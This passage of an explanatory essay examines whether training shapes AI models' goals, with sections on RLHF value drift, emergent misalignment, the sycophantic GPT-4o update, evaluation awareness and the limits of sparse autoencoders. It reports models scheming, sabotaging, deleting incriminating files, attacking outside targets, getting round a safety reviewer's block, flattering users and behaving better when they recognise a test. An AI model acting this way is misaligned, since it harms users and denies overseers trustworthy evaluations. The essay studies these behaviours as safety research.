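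*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined values more directly. The researchers put 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout training, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning, the step before preference training, caused most of the change in answers. On one dataset, it raised a Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and the change was essentially complete after 9% of the training steps. Preference training on a popular dataset usually had a smaller effect. With the standard RLHF algorithm, the probability of a supporting answer rose by 0.05 on abortion, 0.11 on immigration and a more substantial 0.20 on climate change. The preferred and rejected replies in such datasets tend to express nearly the same values, so models can learn little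 about values from comparing them. When the researchers built pairs with contrasting values, preference training could change the models' answers.

The result matters for anyone who credits RLHF with a model's values, although opinions on immigration are not goals. The reward model used in RLHF has biases too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found lasting differences in value biases between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, although enough preference data narrowed the gap.

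### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code containing security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it encouraged users to harm themselves and said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Researchers did not predict emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley and colleagues surveyed experts before publishing and found that the result was highly unexpected. Expecting training to generalise in strange ways, as some people say they always did, doesn't tell anyone which strange behaviour to look for. GPT-4o had been through extensive safety training, and if the field had understood what that training did to the model's goals, someone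 should have been able to predict how a few thousand bad code samples would affect them.

According to the persona selection model, training an assistant on code with undisclosed security flaws makes it more like the sort of character who would write such code, probably someone malicious or careless. Writing insecure code at the user's request is just following instructions, and Marks and colleagues report that training on such requests does not make the assistant broadly misaligned. This is a good explanation, though they offered it after most of the results were known.

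Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found something like this character inside GPT-4o. They reproduced the effect with bad advice on subjects from health to car maintenance, then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find what had changed. Ten features strongly controlled the misalignment, and they called the most powerful one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In a model trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment completely.

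They also repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the safety training had given no noticeable protection. (With reinforcement learning on a different model, o3-mini, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned.) Similarly, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that some of its models started with much lower misalignment rates, but narrow fine-tuning still misaligned them.

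Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) question the character explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data in the base model's internal representation. The closer the prompt, the more malicious the answer after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged answers over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so the relation for single prompts is probably weaker. Models simply told to act evil showed no such pattern, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning switches the whole model to an evil character. Removing the "misalignment direction" found in a model trained on insecure code even made a model trained on bad medical advice worse.

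The size of the effect is also in dispute. Turner and colleagues found it in all nine models they tested, from three families. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traced one apparent recovery from misalignment largely to the length of the training replies. The form of the data may explain some of the disagreement. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average.

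Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, conclude that the cause is still contested. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, and found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in quite different ways. The same caution applies to low rates, because two chatbots that each give harmful replies 1% of the time may have little else in common.

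### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known example of the rater explanation is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to reverse the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

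OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the decision to release the update, which included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy before release and launched the update because of the good test results. It later called this the wrong decision.

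OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. If that is right, the previous version was less sycophantic because of a balance among rewards, and a modest change to that balance was enough to make the model more sycophantic. A model that reliably cared about its users' welfare should have been harder to push into sycophancy, although the reward was changing the model itself, and enough training can presumably change any goal.

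The case shows that a model can do well on its developer's tests and please its users while behaving in a way the developer had explicitly ruled out. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went further, telling Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals" from the ones OpenAI wanted. He infers goals from behavior too quickly, as does the optimistic reading of RLHF. Flattery is no better evidence that a model has the goal of pleasing people than refusals are that it has the goal of avoiding harm, since the model may just have learned an agreeable style.

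### What the defenders of RLHF can fairly say

RLHF's developers mostly didn't claim to have given models good values. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early and influential paper from Anthropic, set out to evaluate training techniques. It declined to define "harmless" and let the raters interpret the word. It claimed to have produced a "relatively" helpful and harmless assistant that did better than the untrained model on nearly every evaluation. The evidence supports this claim about the assistant's behaviour.

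Good behaviour also helps users whatever its cause. Someone in a crisis is better off with a careful answer, and for a chatbot with limited powers, reliable good behaviour may be enough. The cause starts to matter when a model faces situations its training didn't cover, or when one failure would be very harmful.

Wide generalisation is also some evidence about values. A model that had only learned a habit of refusing would be expected to behave well near its training examples but not much beyond them, so good behaviour in unfamiliar settings makes that explanation less likely. In a 2026 interview written up by Qureshi, Owain Evans, who helped discover emergent misalignment, counted today's broadly helpful chatbots as a success for existing techniques and suggested that narrow good training may generalise widely, just as narrow bad training does. But he didn't think current methods were nearly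 reliable enough for much more capable systems. In one of his examples, Claude gave a lower chance of an AI investment bubble bursting when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

If a model plays a decent character in every situation it ever meets, it is hard to say what it lacks by not "really" having good values. For practical purposes, the difference is what could make the model drop the character. Emergent misalignment suggests that at least some models drop it easily.

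### Evidence that would support the stronger claim

To argue that training changed a model's goals, a developer needs tests that the model would be expected to fail if each rival explanation were true. To test whether the model has only learned a habit of refusing, the developer can check that it avoids harm when the danger is spread over a long task and no single request looks alarming, and that it recovers when a reply has started badly. To test the character explanation, the developer can check that the good behaviour survives a change of setting and further training on something unrelated.

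Good behaviour when nobody is grading the model doesn't rule out the rater explanation. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a model trained in 80 environments where cheating was possible. It became willing to mount unauthorised cyberattacks and evade monitoring for the sake of reward, but still behaved well in evaluations without an obvious grader. A more informative test has a grader who rewards the wrong thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) does something similar by training a model on documents about what the grader or the developers want, then comparing how much each belief changes its behaviour. After training that rewarded cheating, models became more sensitive to the grader's wishes, even though the documents never mentioned the cheats the models had learned.

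Failing to find anything wrong is much weaker evidence. Anthropic said in 2026, after cybersecurity incidents involving its models, that its pre-release audits had not revealed how severe the models' misalignment was. A model may also pass an audit because it recognises that it is being tested.

Even a good set of passes would take a while to add up. Start the four explanations at 25% each again, and suppose the model passes three independent tests, one aimed at each rival. As before, the model has a 0.2 chance of passing a test if the explanation it targets is true and a 0.8 chance otherwise. Changed goals then reach

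$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.57$$

A second round of three new tests would bring the figure to about 84%.

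## Checking whether the test itself produced the result

Any test of whether training changed a model's goals assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. The assumption fails if the model recognizes that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves better as a result.

### How recognition can improve a score

Suppose the chatbot from the invented case never gives a harmful reply when it recognises a test, and gives one to 10% of dangerous requests when it takes them for real. If it recognises a share $a$ of the test requests, its measured rate of harmful replies is

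$$a \times 0\% + (1-a) \times 10\%$$

Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 10% of the requests it doesn't recognise as tests, and to none of those it does. If it recognises 20% of the test requests before RLHF and 90% afterwards, its measured rate of harmful replies falls from 8% to 1%. This matches the drop the developer reported, yet users whose requests never look like a test would get harmful replies 10% of the time both before and after RLHF.

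A model that recognises a test may behave differently without trying to fool anyone, because recognition may just make ethical considerations more prominent in its processing. Developers can also accidentally make recognition more likely, for example by training the model on artificial scenarios much like those in the evaluation. But recognition distorts a score only if it changes the model's behaviour, so an evaluator needs evidence about both the recognition and the change.

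### Claude Sonnet 4.5

On one set of 100 prompts, measured misalignment fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The model turned out to be recognising the tests, and when researchers suppressed that recognition, the rate rose to at most 8–9%, depending on the intervention. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* supports these figures, but people often repeat them without mentioning that they come from a single prompt set and that the higher one is a maximum.

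The prompts were honeypots, artificial scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, took them in about 11% of the scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 also remarked on being in a test more than 80% of the time. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the final model with a snapshot from earlier in its training. The feature whose activity on these prompts had grown most was one for fake or suspicious content.

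The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 16.6% of its runs, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. But when AISI asked it to identify tests, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than earlier models. Anthropic infers that the ability may have been there from early on, and that training made its recognition of tests more prominent.

To find out whether recognition affected behaviour, the researchers altered the model's internal activity while it ran, a technique called steering. They gave the model two short texts, one about an AI in a simulated test and one about an AI in an ordinary conversation, and subtracted the activity that the second produced from the activity that the first produced. The result is a direction $v$. During the evaluation, they subtracted a multiple of it from the model's internal state $h$ at every token:

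$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

The model then continues its computation from $h'$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. If $v$ represents "this is a test", the model should behave more as it would if it took the situation to be real. The researchers tried 14 directions, four from pairs of texts like these and ten from sparse autoencoder features.

On the honeypots, every direction made the model mention tests less often. Most directions left the rate of misaligned actions at zero or raised it to between 1% and 5%. The effect was weaker on two other evaluations.

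| Evaluation | Runs that mention a test | Misaligned actions | Misaligned actions after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% at most |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, test awareness could explain most of the improvement over Sonnet 4, since the gap between 8–9% and 11% is only two or three prompts. It seems to explain much less of the improvement on research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time. Anthropic concludes that awareness accounts for some, but not all, of the improvement on certain evaluations.

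Steering may do more than suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested, which makes it hard to be more precise. To check whether merely disturbing the model caused the misbehaviour, Anthropic steered along ten random features at the same strength, and this produced no misaligned actions. But a direction used to suppress recognition might also carry information about ethics, which Anthropic thinks unlikely but can't rule out. Steering might also damage the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the ordinary model refused to delete incriminating files and never mentioned a test. The steered model did its routine work and then deleted the files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when models misbehave without steering.

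The 8% figure could also be too high as an estimate of how the model would behave if it believed the scenarios were real, because it is the highest of 14 results and the researchers had tuned the steering strengths to get the largest visible effect without garbling the output. It could instead be too low if the steering did not fully remove the model's awareness of being tested. There may also be more than one kind of awareness to remove. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that the open model Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it reasoned that the user was testing its abilities than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits.

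Steering has worked in a case where researchers knew the right answer. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add optional notes called type hints to its Python code more often in tests than in real use. Steering made the model write code in tests as it would in deployment. For Sonnet 4.5, nobody has a known right answer to compare with the steered behavior.

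Other evidence suggests that Sonnet 4.5 really did improve. The earlier snapshot was more sensitive to the same steering and sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4, so later training seems to have improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. The blogger Zvi points out in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that scores also rose on tests that could occur unchanged in real use, which contain nothing that would let the model recognise them as tests.

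### The anti-scheming training study

In the same month, Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means pursuing a goal while hiding it. The researchers trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions such as sabotage, strategic deception or deliberately doing badly on a test.

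The research review *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) describes the training. The researchers wrote rules against scheming and showed them to a model in about 950 artificial situations that gave it a reason to break rules covertly. They kept the runs with good reasoning and good outcomes and fine-tuned the models on them with the rules removed. They finished with reinforcement learning, then tested the models on 26 evaluations.

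| Model | Covert actions before | Covert actions after | Mentions of a test before | Mentions of a test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on this and related work at Apollo, Marius Hobbhahn adds that awareness rose even though the researchers had filtered mentions of tests out of the training examples.

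The researchers edited the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, to see whether awareness of being tested caused any of the fall in covert actions. When they removed remarks about being in a test, covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers concluded that some of the measured improvement may come from recognising tests. Hobbhahn doesn't know why the effect wasn't larger, but the models may still recognise a test after the remarks are deleted.

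The figures limit how much *stated* awareness can explain. Mentions of a test rose by 2.2 percentage points in o3. If the rates in the table describe the same runs, that rise can account for at most 2.2 of the 12.6 points by which covert actions fell, and only if every extra run that mentioned a test would otherwise have included a covert action. For o4-mini, the limit is 4.6 of 8.4 points. Unstated awareness could explain more, but editing the written reasoning can't measure it.

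Another reason for caution comes from an experiment in which researchers trained o4-mini to covertly sabotage a hypothetical successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. The model mostly stopped showing the hidden goal, but it still gave misaligned responses 36% of the time when communicating with "trusted allies".

Stated awareness may matter less in other models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which inserting or removing such statements had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

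### Awareness in newer models

Awareness of being evaluated has generally become more common. At one reasoning setting, Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, mentioned being in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo believes that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because of this awareness and the short time Apollo had for testing.

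Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. When the rules didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets, such as open-source software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the targets are fake, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly stated, before acting, that parts of the environment were simulated.

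A fall in stated awareness isn't reassuring either. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5, yet was better at identifying evaluations when asked. Donnelly and colleagues say identification rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* gives 72% to 80%, though both cite the same system card. Anthropic reports significant rates of awareness in Claude Mythos 5, a more recent model, which does not always put that awareness into words.

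### Checks and their weaknesses

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic screened out some implausible scenarios from its automated audits of Sonnet 4.5, and awareness scores were about 25% higher without that filter. But a scenario that looks realistic to its designer may not look realistic to a model. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. Models also have some facts about the world wrong. Hobbhahn describes a test about a successor to o4-mini that Apollo had to rewrite because the model would accept only GPT-5 as the next model. Real chances to commit blackmail or mass sabotage are also so rare that even a well-made test of them may look suspicious.

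A model can't have learned the answers to a test that was built after its training finished. OpenAI built one such test for Astra, which begins just after an automatic safety reviewer has blocked a command. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In a similar evaluation with warnings and access errors, unwanted persistence fell from 64% to 19%. These are good results, but a model can still recognize a new test as a test. OpenAI also planted a forbidden shortcut in some extremely hard hacking problems, without training on that set-up. Sol made a substantial attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. However, the models reasoned significantly more about how OpenAI would grade or monitor them here than in simulated office work. Astra's reasoning of this kind was largely about whether the task was impossible on purpose.

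Evaluators can also compare test results with behaviour in real use. OpenAI came close to this before release by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and having each model complete the last turn with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a fall of 53%. The fall was about 57% in tasks where neither model mentioned an evaluation, so stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain it. The replay still differed from real use, as Astra showed such awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The monitor also relied on the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so some of the fall in flags could reflect less revealing reasoning. Monitoring a model after release avoids the problems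 of simulation, but misbehaviour can then cause real harm.

The remaining option is to measure the model's awareness of being tested directly and discount results where it is high. Asking the model changes the situation, because the question suggests a test. Reading the chain of thought misses whatever the model doesn't write down. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams worked with models trained to use type hints more often in tests. After they eliminated every detected mention of a test from one model's reasoning, its use of type hints still differed by 7.0 percentage points between tests and deployment. In a smaller model, the difference was 65.3 points.

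Reading a model's internal activity is more promising, but not yet reliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier reading that activity could separate test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance in all six models tested. However, a model can represent the two kinds of prompt differently without treating a particular prompt as a test. To check individual prompts, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried ten classifiers and two other kinds of tool for reading internal activity, giving them no information about what the symbol meant. None reliably predicted when the symbol would appear, even though the model was relying on conspicuous cues.

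When a model's awareness of being tested is very high, the evaluator may have to give up on the result. Anthropic declined to report full results from its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Hobbhahn worries that every remedy for this awareness might only make it less visible. A developer who trains a model until it stops mentioning tests may lose the warning sign that is easiest to read.

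## Checking whether a good reconstruction has found a model's real features

Tools for reading a model's internal activity can also score well for the wrong reason. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which OpenAI used to find the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o. An SAE breaks a model's activity into parts and rebuilds the activity from them. Researchers often judge an SAE by how accurately it rebuilds the activity, but accuracy doesn't show that the model itself uses those parts.

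### Superposition

At each token, a language model's internal state is a long list of numbers, with 2,304 per layer in Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several things that seem unrelated. One well-known neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation has been the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions that are exactly perpendicular, but for many more that are nearly so. If feature $j$ has direction $f_j$ and is present with strength $a_j$, the state is

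$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j, \qquad m \gg n$$

Superposition works best when few features are present at once. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in two dimensions, pointing 120° apart. To read a feature's strength, we measure how far the state extends in its direction and count negative readings as zero. If only the first feature is present, at 0.7, the raw readings are 0.7, −0.35 and −0.35, which correctly become 0.7, 0 and 0. But if all three are present, at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, they interfere with one another and the final readings are 0.3, 0 and 0.

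If the hypothesis is right, a neuron is hard to interpret because it contributes to many features, and researchers need to find the directions $f_j$ before they can say what the network represents.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to learn those directions from a large sample of internal states, without labels. Its encoder turns a state $x$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction $d_j$ and adds up the results:

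$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative or small values to zero. The directions $d_j$ form a dictionary, and each entry is meant to match one of the model's features. Many researchers call the entries features too, but using the same word assumes the match they are trying to establish.

In the standard version, training minimises

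$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1\big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original state and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty on the total size of the numbers in $z$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the SAE use fewer entries. Some newer designs set the number of active entries directly. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries for every token, while BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so some tokens can use more entries than others. The average number of active entries is called L0.

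Researchers usually report reconstruction as explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than always guessing the average state scores 0. Neither the loss nor the score uses the true directions $f_j$, because nobody knows them. Researchers hope that a dictionary can rebuild the states accurately from a few entries only if it has found those directions.

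### A perfect reconstruction that misses a feature

A dictionary can reconstruct a model's states perfectly without containing the model's real features. Suppose a model has two features, $f_1 = (1,0)$ for "animal" and $f_2 = (0,1)$ for "dog". Every text about a dog is also about an animal, so the data contain only two states, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. A dictionary of $f_1$ and $f_2$ reconstructs both perfectly, using two entries for the dog texts. A dictionary of $f_1$ and $f_1+f_2$ also reconstructs both perfectly, but uses only one entry for each text.

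To compare the penalties fairly, give every entry a length of 1. The combined entry is then $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and a dog text activates it at $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. If half the texts are about dogs, the results are:

| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Average active entries | Average sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 0 | 1.5 | $1.5\lambda$ |
| $f_1$ and $f_1+f_2$ | 0 | 1 | $1.21\lambda$ |

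Training therefore favors the dictionary with no entry for $f_2$. The encoder can compute the coefficients for this dictionary as $z_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $z_2 = \sqrt{2}\max(0, x_2)$.

Someone inspecting the wrong dictionary might not notice a problem. The combined entry is active exactly when a text is about a dog, so they would label it "dog", and the label would always predict when the entry is active. But if they removed the entry from the state to make the model ignore dogs, they would also remove "animal". The other entry, which they might label "animal", is inactive for every text about a dog. Researchers call this feature absorption.

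A state with $f_2$ but not $f_1$ would expose the mistake, because the closest the wrong dictionary can get to $(0,1)$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$. The training data contain no such state, so the reconstruction score stays perfect.

### Tests on data with known features

Researchers can check whether this matters at a larger scale by creating the features themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated states with 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of entries and the correct L0. They compared every true direction with its nearest entry by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

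In one setting, where all the features were equally common, BatchTopK and two other designs, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained roughly 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit for every sample leaves less room for alternative solutions.

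In the other setting, some features were much more common than others, as seems to be true in real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%.

An SAE can explain so much with so few features because it finds the common ones. With the frequencies in this experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. Missing the rest therefore makes reconstruction only slightly worse. But the features that matter most for safety may well be rare. A feature for deceiving the user, if a model has one, is presumably rarely active in ordinary text.

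A wrong dictionary can even reconstruct better than the right one. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a simulated model with 50 features, about 11 active at a time, some tending to occur together and others apart. They compared an SAE containing exactly the right directions with one trained in the usual way, limiting both to an L0 of 5. The correct SAE had a mean squared error of 4.88, and the trained one 2.73. Neither could use enough entries to represent every active feature separately, and the trained SAE reduced its error by blending features that tend to occur together.

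In a smaller simulation, they started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8 instead of the true 2, and training moved it away from that solution. They also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected reconstruction error, so there is always some small change that lowers the error while making the dictionary worse. Blending can also be negative, with an entry picking up a negative amount of any feature that seldom occurs with its own. For example, an entry for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

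The researchers offer a partial remedy, which is to choose the L0 that gives the lowest average similarity between entries. Blended entries resemble one another, so this L0 should be near the correct one. It was in their simulations, and in Gemma 2 2B the L0 chosen this way matched the best performance on a separate test. They conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. But correcting L0 can't be enough by itself, because the SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues had the right L0 and most still failed.

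An SAE can also find the right feature directions but get their strengths wrong. Cui and colleagues analysed a simplified SAE without a sparsity penalty and showed that, under certain assumptions, a dictionary of the true directions gives the lowest possible reconstruction loss. The strengths this SAE outputs are still often wrong. In one of their examples, three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. The SAE outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the first feature appears to be the strongest when the second actually is. Cui and colleagues guarantee full recovery only when features are so sparse that more than one is almost never present. Their proof covers a simpler network than most SAEs in use, but the errors come from interference, which those SAEs must also handle.

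### Nearly random dictionaries

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs they had prevented from learning properly. If a test measures whether an SAE has found the model's features, the SAEs that couldn't learn properly should do much worse on it.

They mainly used Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 entries. In the mildest handicap, each entry started in a random direction and had to stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of it throughout training. The study's headline results were:

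| Test | What it measures | Ordinary SAE | Nearly random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | How well a short description predicts when an entry is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | How well a single entry detects a concept such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | Whether swapping entries changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

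For the interpretability test, one copy of GPT-4o mini read passages that strongly activated an entry and wrote a description of the entry. Another copy used the description to sort 100 new passages, half of which activated the entry, so guessing would score 0.5. The nearly random SAE had entries for concepts such as deadlines and words expressing kindness. A person browsing them could easily have thought that the SAE had discovered the model's concepts.

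"Nearly random" slightly overstates the constraint. Training can still account for 36% of the squared length of an entry with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction, which leaves room to learn something real. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to 0.57–0.62. Some other scores hardly dropped. At one sparsity level, probing accuracy was 0.70 for both the completely random directions and the ordinary SAE.

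The probing test picks the best entry for each concept from tens of thousands, so some entries are bound to do well by chance. The editing test trains a mask to choose which entries to swap. With so many to choose from, the mask may be responsible for some of the success that people credit to the SAE. Similarly, in the work on causal abstraction, a flexible map could make an untrained network match an algorithm.

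Another check is to repeat the training. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose, which found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features even when the runs differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. If two SAEs have different entries, at least one doesn't have the complete list. Each could still have found a different part of it, so disagreement doesn't show that the entries are meaningless. Agreement would be reassuring but not conclusive, because both SAEs could be wrong in the same way. In the example with the dogs, training favors the wrong dictionary in every run for the same reason.

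### Google DeepMind's experience

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and mostly judged progress by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed a model's activations at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but the team later said it had learned little from them about whether SAEs would make models understandable. Nobody could say how low the reconstruction error needed to be, or what a somewhat lower error would make possible.

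Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, then tried SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt. They compared them with linear probes, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of all the numbers in the model's state. They expected a probe built on a few SAE entries to be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data, and so to cope better with jailbreaks it had never seen. (Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.)

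Instead, the linear probes were nearly perfect, even on new jailbreaks. A single SAE entry couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 entries together could, and also did well on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original state also did worse on new prompts, which suggests that the reconstruction left out some information about harmful intent.

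The SAEs did quickly reveal a problem with the training data. The harmful and harmless prompts had different formatting, such as closing brackets, so a probe could use the formatting to tell them apart. The team fixed this before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probes. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods when looking for such accidental patterns. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

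DeepMind's team gave SAEs a lower priority as part of a wider change in its research strategy. Smith and colleagues said SAEs were unlikely to be a "game-changer" and that the field had probably invested too much in them, but still recommended them for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for. The team has since credited SAEs with discoveries of this kind, such as the finding that models represent whether they can recall facts about a given person or thing. Researchers can't make such a discovery with a linear probe because they have to decide beforehand what it should detect.

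### How much the evidence supports

Good scores on the usual metrics don't establish that an SAE has found a model's true features. This is the mildest conclusion from these results, and the evidence for it is very strong. Researchers have built cases in which reconstruction is good but the features are wrong, and nearly random SAEs score close to ordinary ones on the other common tests. Korznikov and colleagues claim no more than this, and describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

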